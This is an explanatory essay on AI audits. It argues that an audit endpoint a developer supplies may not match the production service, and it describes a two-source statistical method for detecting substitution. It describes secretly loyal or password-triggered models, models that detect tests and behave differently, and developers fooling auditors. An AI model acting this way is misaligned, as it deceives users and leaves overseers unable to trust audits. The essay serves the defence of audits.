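# Anonymous sampling of production AI services and developer-provided audit endpoints

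## What auditors are given and what the public receives

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI system or the company that developed it. They test what the system can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether it behaves as the company claims. Governments, customers and insurers rely on their findings. The developer usually runs the machines that answer the auditors' questions, and it gives auditors an audit endpoint, an interface or copy of the model provided specifically for them. Everyone else, paying or not, uses the production service, which is the app or the API through which other firms' software calls the model. Nothing guarantees that the audit endpoint and the production service match. One way to check is anonymous sampling, in which the auditor questions the production service through ordinary accounts and compares the answers with those from the audit endpoint.

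Suppose an auditor has access to an audit endpoint for two weeks, runs several thousand test questions and finds nothing wrong. The auditor can vouch for the copy of the model behind that endpoint. The results don't show whether the public uses the same copy, because every answer came from a machine that the developer chose and set up.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model that was released to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models know about biology, several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. SecureBio reported results for one checkpoint "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate", and for a "railfree" variant of it, which lacks the model's trained refusals as well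 as the filters. It tested the safeguards only after the limited release. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) also received the final checkpoint and a railfree version from OpenAI through an API. None of this reflects badly on OpenAI, but a dishonest developer would describe the checkpoint in the same words.

Auditors also have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had four business days for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

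*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance and treats the lowest as the best of current practice. An audit at that level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors largely accept the company's statements as true. Auditors do not verify that the model they examine is the one the company deploys until the next level, which takes months and costs around $1 million or more. Even then, they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper stresses that the cost figures are loose estimates.

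### One message through the service

It is misleading to say that "the model" answers a user, because the model is only one part of the deployed system. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), submitted to the US standards agency by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies add safeguards to a model before they deploy it, so the deployed system often behaves differently and needs different tests. For example, when the manager of a small clinic asks a chat app which of two accounting programs to buy, the reply depends on both the model and any safeguards added to it.

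Before a question reaches any model, the service checks the account's plan, the features it may use, and whether its earlier requests have raised flags. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported a restriction of this sort, under which two people who ask the same security question of a product with the same name may get different help. An auditor's account also has its own permissions, but more importantly, the developer knows whose account it is. With a line or two of code, the developer can use that knowledge to treat the auditor's traffic differently at every later step.

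The question goes next to a router, software that decides which model answers each request. It may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, or shift traffic when machines are busy. An audit endpoint that connects directly to one named model bypasses the router, so the auditor may be testing a model that never receives the clinic's question.

The service now places a system prompt before the manager's words. This prompt contains the provider's standing instructions on matters such as tone, forbidden topics and tool use, and users usually don't see it. The app's system prompt may be pages long, while the audit endpoint may have a short one or none. The system prompt is also the easiest layer to change. Someone with the right access could add a sentence favouring one accounting firm on Tuesday and delete it on Friday, without a training run that might leave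 a trace.

The model itself may also differ. The production service may run a later checkpoint than the auditor had, or a version with extra training, and very often it runs a compressed one. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the practice of testing a model at full precision and then shipping a quantised build, which costs less to run because it stores the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, less precisely. Ferrara compressed several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and changed nothing else. The compressed builds still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but roughly one in four of their open-ended answers included an unprompted stereotype. He is less sure that heavier compression reliably makes a model more biased, because that result depended on which model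 scored the answers. His finding about labels may matter more to auditors. In the cases he examined, the stated precision understated the real compression by a factor of three to 14, so a developer could report the precision of its production model in good faith and still mislead.

Identical weights can also produce different answers under different sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which one model's score on a science test ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on such settings and the wording of the prompt.

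Filters are separate programs that screen incoming questions, outgoing answers, or both. OpenAI switched them off for SecureBio. A virologist might run into them daily, though the clinic manager will never notice them.

The service may also let the model search the web, run code or read files, and it may give the model notes from the user's earlier conversations, called memory. If the advice on accounting software depends on search results, an audit endpoint without search will give different advice. The software that connects a model to its tools also has a large effect. Epoch AI found that changing only this software moved GPT-5's score on a benchmark of programming repairs by up to 11 percentage points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Memory is even harder to reproduce, because a new test account has none.

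The answer on the manager's screen may be cut short by a length limit and usually leaves out the model's full working. Auditors may get more. METR, for example, received the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

The configuration is everything on this route apart from the weights, and a copy of the weights alone reproduces none of it. SecureBio therefore asks developers for both a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy, with its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards in place, and a version without safety filters or safety training. It also publishes which configurations it had access to for each test.

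### Planned, accidental and deliberate differences

Auditors want some of these differences. Testing with the filters on shows how well the filters work but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past them, so a worst-case test needs an unfiltered version that the public should never receive. Other planned differences are commercial: free users may get a smaller model than subscribers, and a large customer may have its own settings. A planned difference does not harm an audit if the developer declares it and the auditor's report repeats it. Problems arise when readers mistake a finding about the unfiltered or subscriber version for one about the service in general.

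Accidental differences between deployments of the same model can be large. Epoch AI ran the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on the same science test through 15 companies that host it, and The Decoder reports that it scored around 80 percent at some and below 40 percent at others. Epoch AI traced errors like these to rate limits, empty or truncated answers, lower length limits than the hosts advertised, and parameters that were not passed on correctly. These were third-party hosts, and fewer parties can introduce errors when a developer serves its own model. Still, anyone who saw 80 percent on an audit endpoint and 40 percent in production would suspect a different model, when serving errors could easily be the cause.

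Companies plan staged rollouts, but any resulting mismatch with an audit is a by-product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations first and announced it for paying ChatGPT users and the API over the following days, so for a while different users had different models. Over longer periods, the service can change so much that the audit no longer describes it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise three times over 13 months, with 248,400 API calls in all. One model, called under the same identifier a year later, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The providers' own documents allowed them to change or retire models with between zero and six months' notice.

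Substitution means serving a different model or configuration from the one claimed or audited. Providers who do it knowingly usually do it for money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a host that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion parameters can run the one with 70 billion, or a heavily quantised build, and keep the difference in computing costs. To make detection harder, the host can send some requests to the genuine model and the rest to the substitute. It can also try to recognise test questions, for instance by matching them against known benchmarks, and serve the genuine model only to those. The literature calls substitution fairwashing when the aim is to look compliant to auditors while users get other answers, which is similar to what carmakers have done with emissions tests.

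The hard part of cheating in that scheme is recognising the test. A host that serves anonymous customers has to guess from the wording of a question whether an auditor wrote it. With an audit endpoint, the host knows that every question sent there comes from an auditor.

### Four ways to look

Auditors can use four kinds of evidence. Two of them, undeclared accounts and real traffic, each provide a second source, meaning a record of the service's behaviour that the developer did not prepare for the auditor.

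The audit endpoint gives auditors the deepest view, with filters off, raw reasoning visible and, in some cases, access to the weights. The developer supplies everything they see through it.

An undeclared account is an ordinary customer account that an auditor uses without telling the developer. The auditor's queries reach the production service by the same route as the clinic manager's question, but the auditor sees only what a customer sees and may be breaking the terms of use.

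A sample of real traffic consists of exchanges between users and the service, which users might donate or a business customer might have on record. It shows what people received, including any effects of the service's memory, but the auditor cannot choose the questions.

Technical proof uses cryptography or special hardware to show which model produced an answer. In hardware attestation, for example, the hardware signs a statement of exactly which software and model it is running. Technical proof needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues place hardware attestation at their highest level of assurance, which they judged infeasible in January 2026.

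### Secret loyalties and the clean copy

A cheaper model gives users somewhat less accurate answers. It would be worse if the service secretly worked for someone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes models whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. To count as a secret loyalty, the disposition must be one that someone caused on purpose, so a model that favours one accounting firm because its training text happened to praise that firm is merely biased. Nor does the term cover a preference that the developer documents openly.

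The paper is also a research agenda, and it classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of conditions that activate the loyalty, from a trigger defined by the attacker, such as a particular string of characters, to the model continually judging from context whether to act. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model then does, from one act fixed in advance to whatever it chooses. A coding model that inserts a certain security flaw whenever it encounters a certain password is narrow on both dimensions. An assistant that considers in every task whether and how it could help its principal is broad on both.

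As a proof of concept, researchers have trained open-weight models to have loyalties that audits relying only on questions and answers fail to detect. In 2025, xAI's deployed model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence of intent, and xAI called the behavior unintended.

A developer that had built a broad loyalty into its product would have good reason to show auditors a copy without it. Auditors are more likely to notice a loyalty that activates often, and those with access to raw reasoning or weights have more places to look. Training a model to hide its loyalty under that scrutiny is difficult and may fail, whereas the developer could easily point the audit endpoint at a checkpoint from before the loyalty was added, leaving the auditor with nothing to find. The stakes could be high enough to tempt someone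 to do this. Forethought, in a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that secretly loyal systems might pass their loyalties on to later generations until militaries deploy them.

A single engineer or executive who controls deployment could alter the production service while colleagues give auditors the official build in good faith. Adding a sentence to the system prompt or a rule to the router can be enough to produce disloyal answers, even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights. The developer's assurance that the two copies match would then be sincere but false, and its safety staff would repeat it in interviews.

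If a model's secret loyalty is triggered by a password, the principal it serves has much less need to give auditors a clean copy. The auditor will almost certainly never type the password, so the same disloyal model can serve both endpoints and pass a comparison between them. A disloyal model could also escape detection through evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested and act on it. Evaluators who spoke to NPR worry that models increasingly change their behaviour to pass tests. Such a model could behave well on the audit endpoint and badly in production even if the weights and configuration were identical.

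## Cases in which inspectors were shown something different

Companies outside AI, the best known being Volkswagen, have shown inspectors something different from what they gave customers. Court cases, leaks and independent measurements have revealed how some of them did it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From the 2009 model year until 2015, Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that ran the emissions controls fully only during an official test. The test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a public schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a September 2015 notice of violation that the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car whose wheels turn at the prescribed speeds while the steering wheel stays still is almost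 certainly on rollers.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring diesel emissions in ordinary driving, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove around California. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory. A BMW tested the same way on the road mostly stayed within the limit, which made a fault in the instruments unlikely.

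The road tests could not show why the cars behaved differently. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that fixed little. It admitted what the software did only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

### Uber's Greyball

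Uber identified individual inspectors, rather than detecting a test procedure as Volkswagen's software did. Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* reported in March 2017 that Uber had a tool called Greyball, which it used in cities where officials were trying to catch its drivers working without permission. Uber staff drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched for people who kept opening and closing the app inside it. They also checked whether a customer's credit card was linked to an institution such as a police credit union, and searched social media profiles. Some officials bought cheap phones to open many accounts, and Uber employees went to electronics shops to look up the device numbers of the cheapest models on sale.

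Once Uber had tagged an account, the account's owner saw a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist or no cars at all. In late 2014 a code inspector in Portland, Oregon, tried to hail Uber cars as part of an operation against the company and couldn't get a ride. He could not tell from his phone whether the app was rigged or he was just unlucky. The city later found that Uber had tagged the accounts of 16 officials and refused 29 of their ride requests over two weeks that December.

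An untagged account on the same street corner would have shown different cars, so comparing the two could have exposed Greyball. Instead, four current and former employees told Isaac about it, and he obtained internal documents. Uber had tagged the officials on purpose, so there is little doubt about its intent. The company first defended Greyball as a way to refuse service to people who broke its terms, including opponents who worked with officials on stings, but within days it prohibited using the tool against regulators. Greyball also had defensible uses, such as hiding drivers from people who might attack them. AI services likewise have ordinary reasons to treat accounts differently, so finding that a developer can do this is weak evidence that it does so to deceive auditors.

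### Research data from Facebook and TikTok

Social media companies also give researchers data through special channels, which work much like an audit endpoint. Facebook gave academics a dataset on how its users interacted with content, through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that its figures did not match those in a public Facebook report on popular posts. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their political leanings. Studies of American politics that used the dataset were therefore skewed toward more political users.

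Craig Timberg reported in *The Washington Post* that Facebook had left its least political users out of a dataset it gave to researchers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites his article as an example of errors that undermine published academic work. Facebook did not have to recognise an inspection, because the dataset went only to researchers. The company apologised and called the omission a technical error. The direction of the error fits that explanation, because the omission would have made Facebook look more political than it was, and the company had no obvious reason to want that.

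The evidence on TikTok is weaker. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, reports that researchers found significant differences between data from TikTok's official API and what the public could see on the platform around the 2024 European elections. The paper cites this as evidence that fairwashing "is not theoretical", but a discrepancy alone doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Godinot and colleagues cite studies of this kind under the practical difficulties of auditing, alongside delays and errors, and discuss deliberate manipulation separately.

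Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also argue, as part of a formal model of such deception, that if an API should return exactly what the website displays, any discrepancy would signal intentional manipulation. That seems too strict, because software can lose data when copying it. Facebook omitted half of its American users from a dataset, with no sign that it did so deliberately.

Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. If such a change reaches both researchers and ordinary users, comparing what the two groups see will not reveal it.

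### Searches in Meta's Ad Library

Meta has also prepared for inspections without making a separate version for the inspectors. Its Ad Library is a database that anyone can use to search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about the many scam advertisements, and Meta realised that the regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well it was dealing with the scams. It feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

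Reuters described Meta's response in a December 2025 article based on internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. A legislator from Japan's governing party told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but it is unclear how much the cleaner search results contributed to that outcome.

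Meta then extended the method to other markets, compiling keyword lists for each country that one document described as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It made the library show only active ads by default, so that ads it had already blocked no longer turned up in searches. It also reran its enforcement checks on every ad that appeared in a new search. A search for scam ads could therefore lead to the removal of the ads it found, while ads that nobody searched for were not checked again.

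Godinot and colleagues write that Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used. According to the Reuters article, however, Meta took the keywords from Japanese users of the library in general and expected regulators to type something similar. Meta therefore didn't have to recognise the regulators, and an official who searched anonymously from a home computer would have found the same clean results.

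Comparing the ad library with the platforms would not have helped either, since Meta had deleted the ads from both. The regulators would have been wrong to treat a handful of predictable searches as a sample of everything on the platforms. An AI developer could do much the same as Meta by correcting its model's answers to well-known audit questions, both in production and on the audit endpoint. The two would then match on those questions, and the auditor would learn little about the model's other answers.

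The evidence of intent is unusually direct, because Meta staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that removing scam ads is not misleading, because the company removes them from its systems overall and fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He is right that the deletions removed real scams, but staff looked for the ones an inspector was likely to see and described their aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

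Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who wrote the article, had already run a test that Meta could not have prepared for by searching its library. In November 2025, under his real name, he bought ads that promised a weekly return of 10 percent. He bought them through advertising agencies, some of which Meta listed as partners. His account appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The ads reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, all markets where Meta had used the tactics it developed in Japan. The test showed that Meta's review let an obvious scam through, though a few ads from one buyer can't show how common scams are.

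### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The AI case involves LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies advertise their rankings. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put that version in second place.

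People who tried Maverick elsewhere soon reported that it performed quite differently, even with Meta's recommended system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head contests, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth.

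The drop from second to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference between the two versions. As The Decoder pointed out, the differences between models' scores were often marginal, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have received a different model from the one that was ranked.

LMArena mildly criticized Meta in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. It said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a special version tuned to please human voters. LMArena also said it was updating its own policies.

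According to the news site AiNews, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the variant was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said users saw uneven quality because the services hosting Llama 4 needed several days to get their set-ups working properly. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets. Set-up problems at the hosts may well explain some of the early complaints, but they don't explain why Meta submitted one model to the leaderboard and released another.

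Meta did not need to detect a test, because it supplied the model to LMArena itself. It is less clear whether Meta meant to mislead people. The German technology site heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental", but that the label did not indicate that the results did not apply to the freely available model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account is the strongest evidence of intent, though he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta.

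LMArena's rules had made such things easy. The site let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by luck, so the best score would have overstated the model's quality. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available through the public API. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

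### How the differences came to light

Outsiders found the Volkswagen, Facebook, TikTok and Maverick discrepancies by comparing what inspectors or researchers received with other evidence they could obtain. Greyball and the Ad Library searches became public through employees or internal documents. Comparison alone did not establish intent in any of the six cases. Volkswagen could still blame technical faults for emissions up to 35 times the limit until it confessed.

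None of these cases involves an AI developer that served safety auditors a doctored model. Maverick comes closest, but LMArena measures which answers people like rather than safety, and the public could download the released model and check whether it matched the one tested. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed model, and auditors usually take the company's word for which model they are examining, so a doctored one could easily go unnoticed.

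| Case | Recognition signal | Exposing source | Proof of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure typical of a laboratory test | Road tests by West Virginia University | Company's admission in 2015 and guilty plea in 2017 |
| Uber's Greyball | Location, payment cards, phones, social media and use of the app | Current and former employees, and internal documents | Deliberate tagging of officials' accounts |
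| Facebook's dataset | None needed, as only researchers received it | Facebook's public report on popular posts | None; Facebook called it a technical error |
| TikTok's research API | None needed, as researchers had their own interface | TikTok's public interface | None |
| Meta's Ad Library | Search terms that regulators were likely to use | Internal documents that Reuters reviewed | Staff's written aim of making content "not findable"; Meta denies misleading anyone |
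| Llama 4 Maverick | None needed, as Meta submitted the model itself | The released model, tested elsewhere and then by LMArena | Meta acknowledged a chat-optimised variant; intent to mislead remains disputed |

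## Why an audit needs both a developer endpoint and a second source

An auditor who suspects that the developer has doctored the audit endpoint could query the production service through ordinary accounts instead. This would remove the easiest way to cheat, but also most of what makes a safety audit useful.

### The case for audit endpoints

Auditors using ordinary accounts can test a model only after its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators without earlier access cannot find a dangerous capability until the public can already use it. Companies also use some systems only internally, out of reach of customer accounts, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover those as well.

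After the release, safeguards make it harder for customers to test what a model can do. If the model gives a vague answer to a question about growing a pathogen, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safety training suppressed the answer. An auditor with access to an unrestricted version and the raw chain of thought has a much better chance of finding out.

An audit endpoint can also return signals from inside the model. One is the log-probability of each token, which measures how likely the model was to produce that fragment of text. If a model must answer "A" or "B" when asked which product to buy, a customer would have to ask hundreds of times to estimate how often it picks A, while an auditor with log-probabilities can calculate the odds from a single reply. Some developers might also let auditors retrain a copy of the model or inspect its activations, the numbers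 it computes while producing an answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, question-and-answer tests alone have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger.

Testing through customer accounts is also slow. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots through their ordinary web pages and sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid setting off the companies' bot detection. At that pace, one pass through the 28,659 general-knowledge and reasoning questions they started from would take about 24 days. They used a shortened set of 858 instead. The developer can lift the limit on an audit endpoint.

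Developers can also tell auditors things they would not publish, such as what is in the training data, the results of internal tests or the thresholds that trigger filters. Some of this would help a competitor or an attacker, and a model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire after the audit keep those risks manageable, but no developer could offer the same access to anonymous customers.

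Even full access to a model's weights doesn't show an auditor whether the public gets the same model, because the developer could supply a clean copy and deploy a different one. Even an honest developer may give auditors a version that differs from the released one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that the evaluators' version no longer represents it.

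### The case for undeclared accounts

An undeclared account gives an auditor the same service that customers get. Two studies from 2026 suggest how much this matters even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Both compared a company's chat app with its public API, which resembles an audit endpoint in that it bypasses much of the app's configuration.

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models on the companies' APIs. Across nine benchmarks, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and all seven systems did worse on the chat pages. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model sides with the narrator in both of two opposite versions of a dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API.

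The researchers then tried to make the APIs behave like the apps by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly and varying the temperature and reasoning settings. For the five systems with known prompts, adding the prompt reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that each app and API ran the same checkpoint, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves. Either way, an auditor who had tested only the API would have been wrong about the app.

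Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used a second AI model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in long conversations with ChatGPT. They ran these conversations through new paid accounts and through API endpoints that OpenAI offers specifically for evaluating how the app behaves. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the endpoint, where it also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, so the endpoint made the app look safer than it was. The study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, and the researchers reached the endpoints through a reseller. Still, nobody could have corrected for the gap, because its direction changed from one model to the next. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*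 (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires, also found less hostility through the API than in the app.

Kirgis and colleagues retested one API endpoint after two months and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor with an undeclared account can repeat the same prompts at any time without asking the developer to reopen the audit endpoint.

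| Question | Audit endpoint | Undeclared account |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model dangerous before release? | Yes, if the developer grants early access | No |
| What could it do without its safeguards? | Yes, with filters and refusals removed | Only as far as the auditor can get past them |
| Does it contain a hidden behaviour? | Sometimes, with access to its internals | Only if a prompt happens to trigger it |
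| How does a system used only inside the company behave? | Yes, if the developer grants access | No |
| What do customers receive today? | No | Yes, for the plans and settings tested |
| Has the service changed since the audit? | No | Often, by repeating earlier prompts |
| Did the developer audit the same system that it sells? | Not alone | Not alone |

An auditor can answer the last question only by comparing the two.

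### What a single source cannot expose

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of audit. For example, software might decide which job applicants to invite for an interview. The auditor sends profiles to the audit endpoint and checks whether women's acceptance rate is at least 80 percent of men's, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. The developer sees every profile the auditor sends and knows the rule.

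If the production system already passes the audit, the developer has no reason to lie. If it fails, the developer can look for a set of answers that would pass and return those instead. Such a set must exist, because a test that no answers could pass would fail every developer and be useless to the auditor. A fair system might have given the same answers, so an auditor who sees nothing else cannot detect the substitution. Sending more profiles won't help, because the developer can doctor those answers too.

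The proof assumes that the developer can give a compliant answer to every question the auditor asks. That is trivial when the answers are yes or no. To deceive the auditor of a chatbot, the developer needs a substitute model that behaves well in open conversation, and a clumsy one might contradict itself. But the developer of a secretly loyal model could use a checkpoint from before the loyalty was added.

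Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also try to calculate what share of its answers a developer must alter to fool an auditor who has only one source, but their formula cannot be right as printed. It divides the auditor's margin of error by 0.8 − 1/Y, where Y is the share of men whom the system accepts on the audit endpoint. Since Y cannot exceed 1, 1/Y is at least 1, so the divisor is negative and the formula gives a negative share of answers.

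Suppose the production system accepts 50 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women. To reach 80 percent of the men's rate, the audit endpoint must accept 40 women, so the developer has to turn 28 of the 88 rejections into acceptances. Those 28 changes affect 32 percent of the rejected women, but only 14 percent of all 200 answers.

An auditor who already knows the right answers may still need a second source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who holds data with known correct answers and suspects manipulation when the audit answers contain too many errors. If the developer knows the data too, as it would with a public benchmark, it can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

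Private data work better, but the auditor has to tolerate honest mistakes, and the developer can hide its alterations among them. In simulations with US census records and photographs of celebrities, a developer could conceal a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Audits of up to 5,000 examples prevented this concealment in only one of the four cases shown, in which the model judged whether someone was smiling. Good models make so few mistakes on that task that extra errors are easy to notice.

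Many questions to a chatbot, such as which accounting program a particular clinic should buy, have no known correct answer that an auditor could look up in a database. The auditor would do better to compare the audit endpoint's answers with the production system's. The 2025 paper calls this comparison ideal but unrealistic. That is fair for software used inside a company's hiring department, but anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and ask it questions.

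### How a two-source audit works

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set out such an audit in six steps:

1. The developer sets up an audit endpoint, which the paper assumes the law requires.
2. The auditor sends questions to it.
3. The developer decides whether to answer with the production system or with a compliant substitute, and keeps to that choice for every question.
4. The auditor records the answers.
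5. The auditor collects answers from a second source that the developer has not manipulated, predicts from each one what the audit endpoint should have said, and counts the mismatches.
6. The auditor checks the audit answers for unfairness and, separately, checks whether there are more mismatches than an honest developer would produce.

The auditor reports the two results of step 6 separately, because discriminating and concealing discrimination call for different legal responses. A developer might also falsify the answers of a fair system.

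Step 5 involves prediction because the two sources rarely match exactly. An audit endpoint for hiring software may have a field for gender where the public application form has only a name, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names and will sometimes be wrong. With a chatbot, the auditor can send exactly the same prompt to both sources, but the answers will sometimes differ because of random sampling, even if the provider is honest. The auditor therefore needs to know how many mismatches are too many.

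Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 prompts to both sources and marks each pair of answers as a match or a mismatch. This is possible when, for instance, the model must choose from a list; free text needs other tests. If the two answers differ 6 percent of the time even when the developer is honest, the number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution. It will be 12 on average, but chance can easily bring it to 15 or 16.

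Suppose the auditor wants to accuse an honest developer at most 5 percent of the time. The threshold is then 19 mismatches, which an honest developer reaches with a probability of 3.3 percent. A threshold of 18 would be slightly too low, at 5.7 percent. (Step 6 as printed in the paper would flag 18, while the paper's formula for detection counts from 19.)

If the developer alters some of its audit answers, the chance of a mismatch on any one prompt becomes

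a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the share of answers it alters and e is the honest mismatch rate. The first part covers altered answers that show up as mismatches, and the second covers unaltered answers that differ by chance. When the developer alters 10 percent of its answers, the formula gives 14.8 percent, or about 30 mismatches in 200. The auditor then reaches the threshold 99 percent of the time. When it alters only 2 percent, the auditor should expect about 16 mismatches and will catch the developer just 21 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the auditor would need roughly 1,200 prompts.

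### Who sets the expected error rate

These results depend heavily on the assumed disagreement rate of 6 percent. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to each chat app five times and measured how often two runs disagreed about whether the answer was right. The rate was 2.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.1 percent for GPT 5.4 Thinking. If the honest rate is 9.1 percent and the auditor assumes 6, an auditor using a threshold of 19 will falsely accuse an honest developer almost half the time.

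An auditor can't rely on the developer alone for the expected mismatch rate, even though the developer knows the service best. A developer that plans to alter 10 percent of its answers could claim that honest answers differ 15 percent of the time because of load balancing and safety filters. The auditor would then raise the threshold to about 40 mismatches, and the developer would pass because its alterations would produce about 30. Sending more prompts would not help, because the threshold would rise along with the number of mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who influences the expected rate can always pass this way, and they compare the remedy to the independence of financial auditors.

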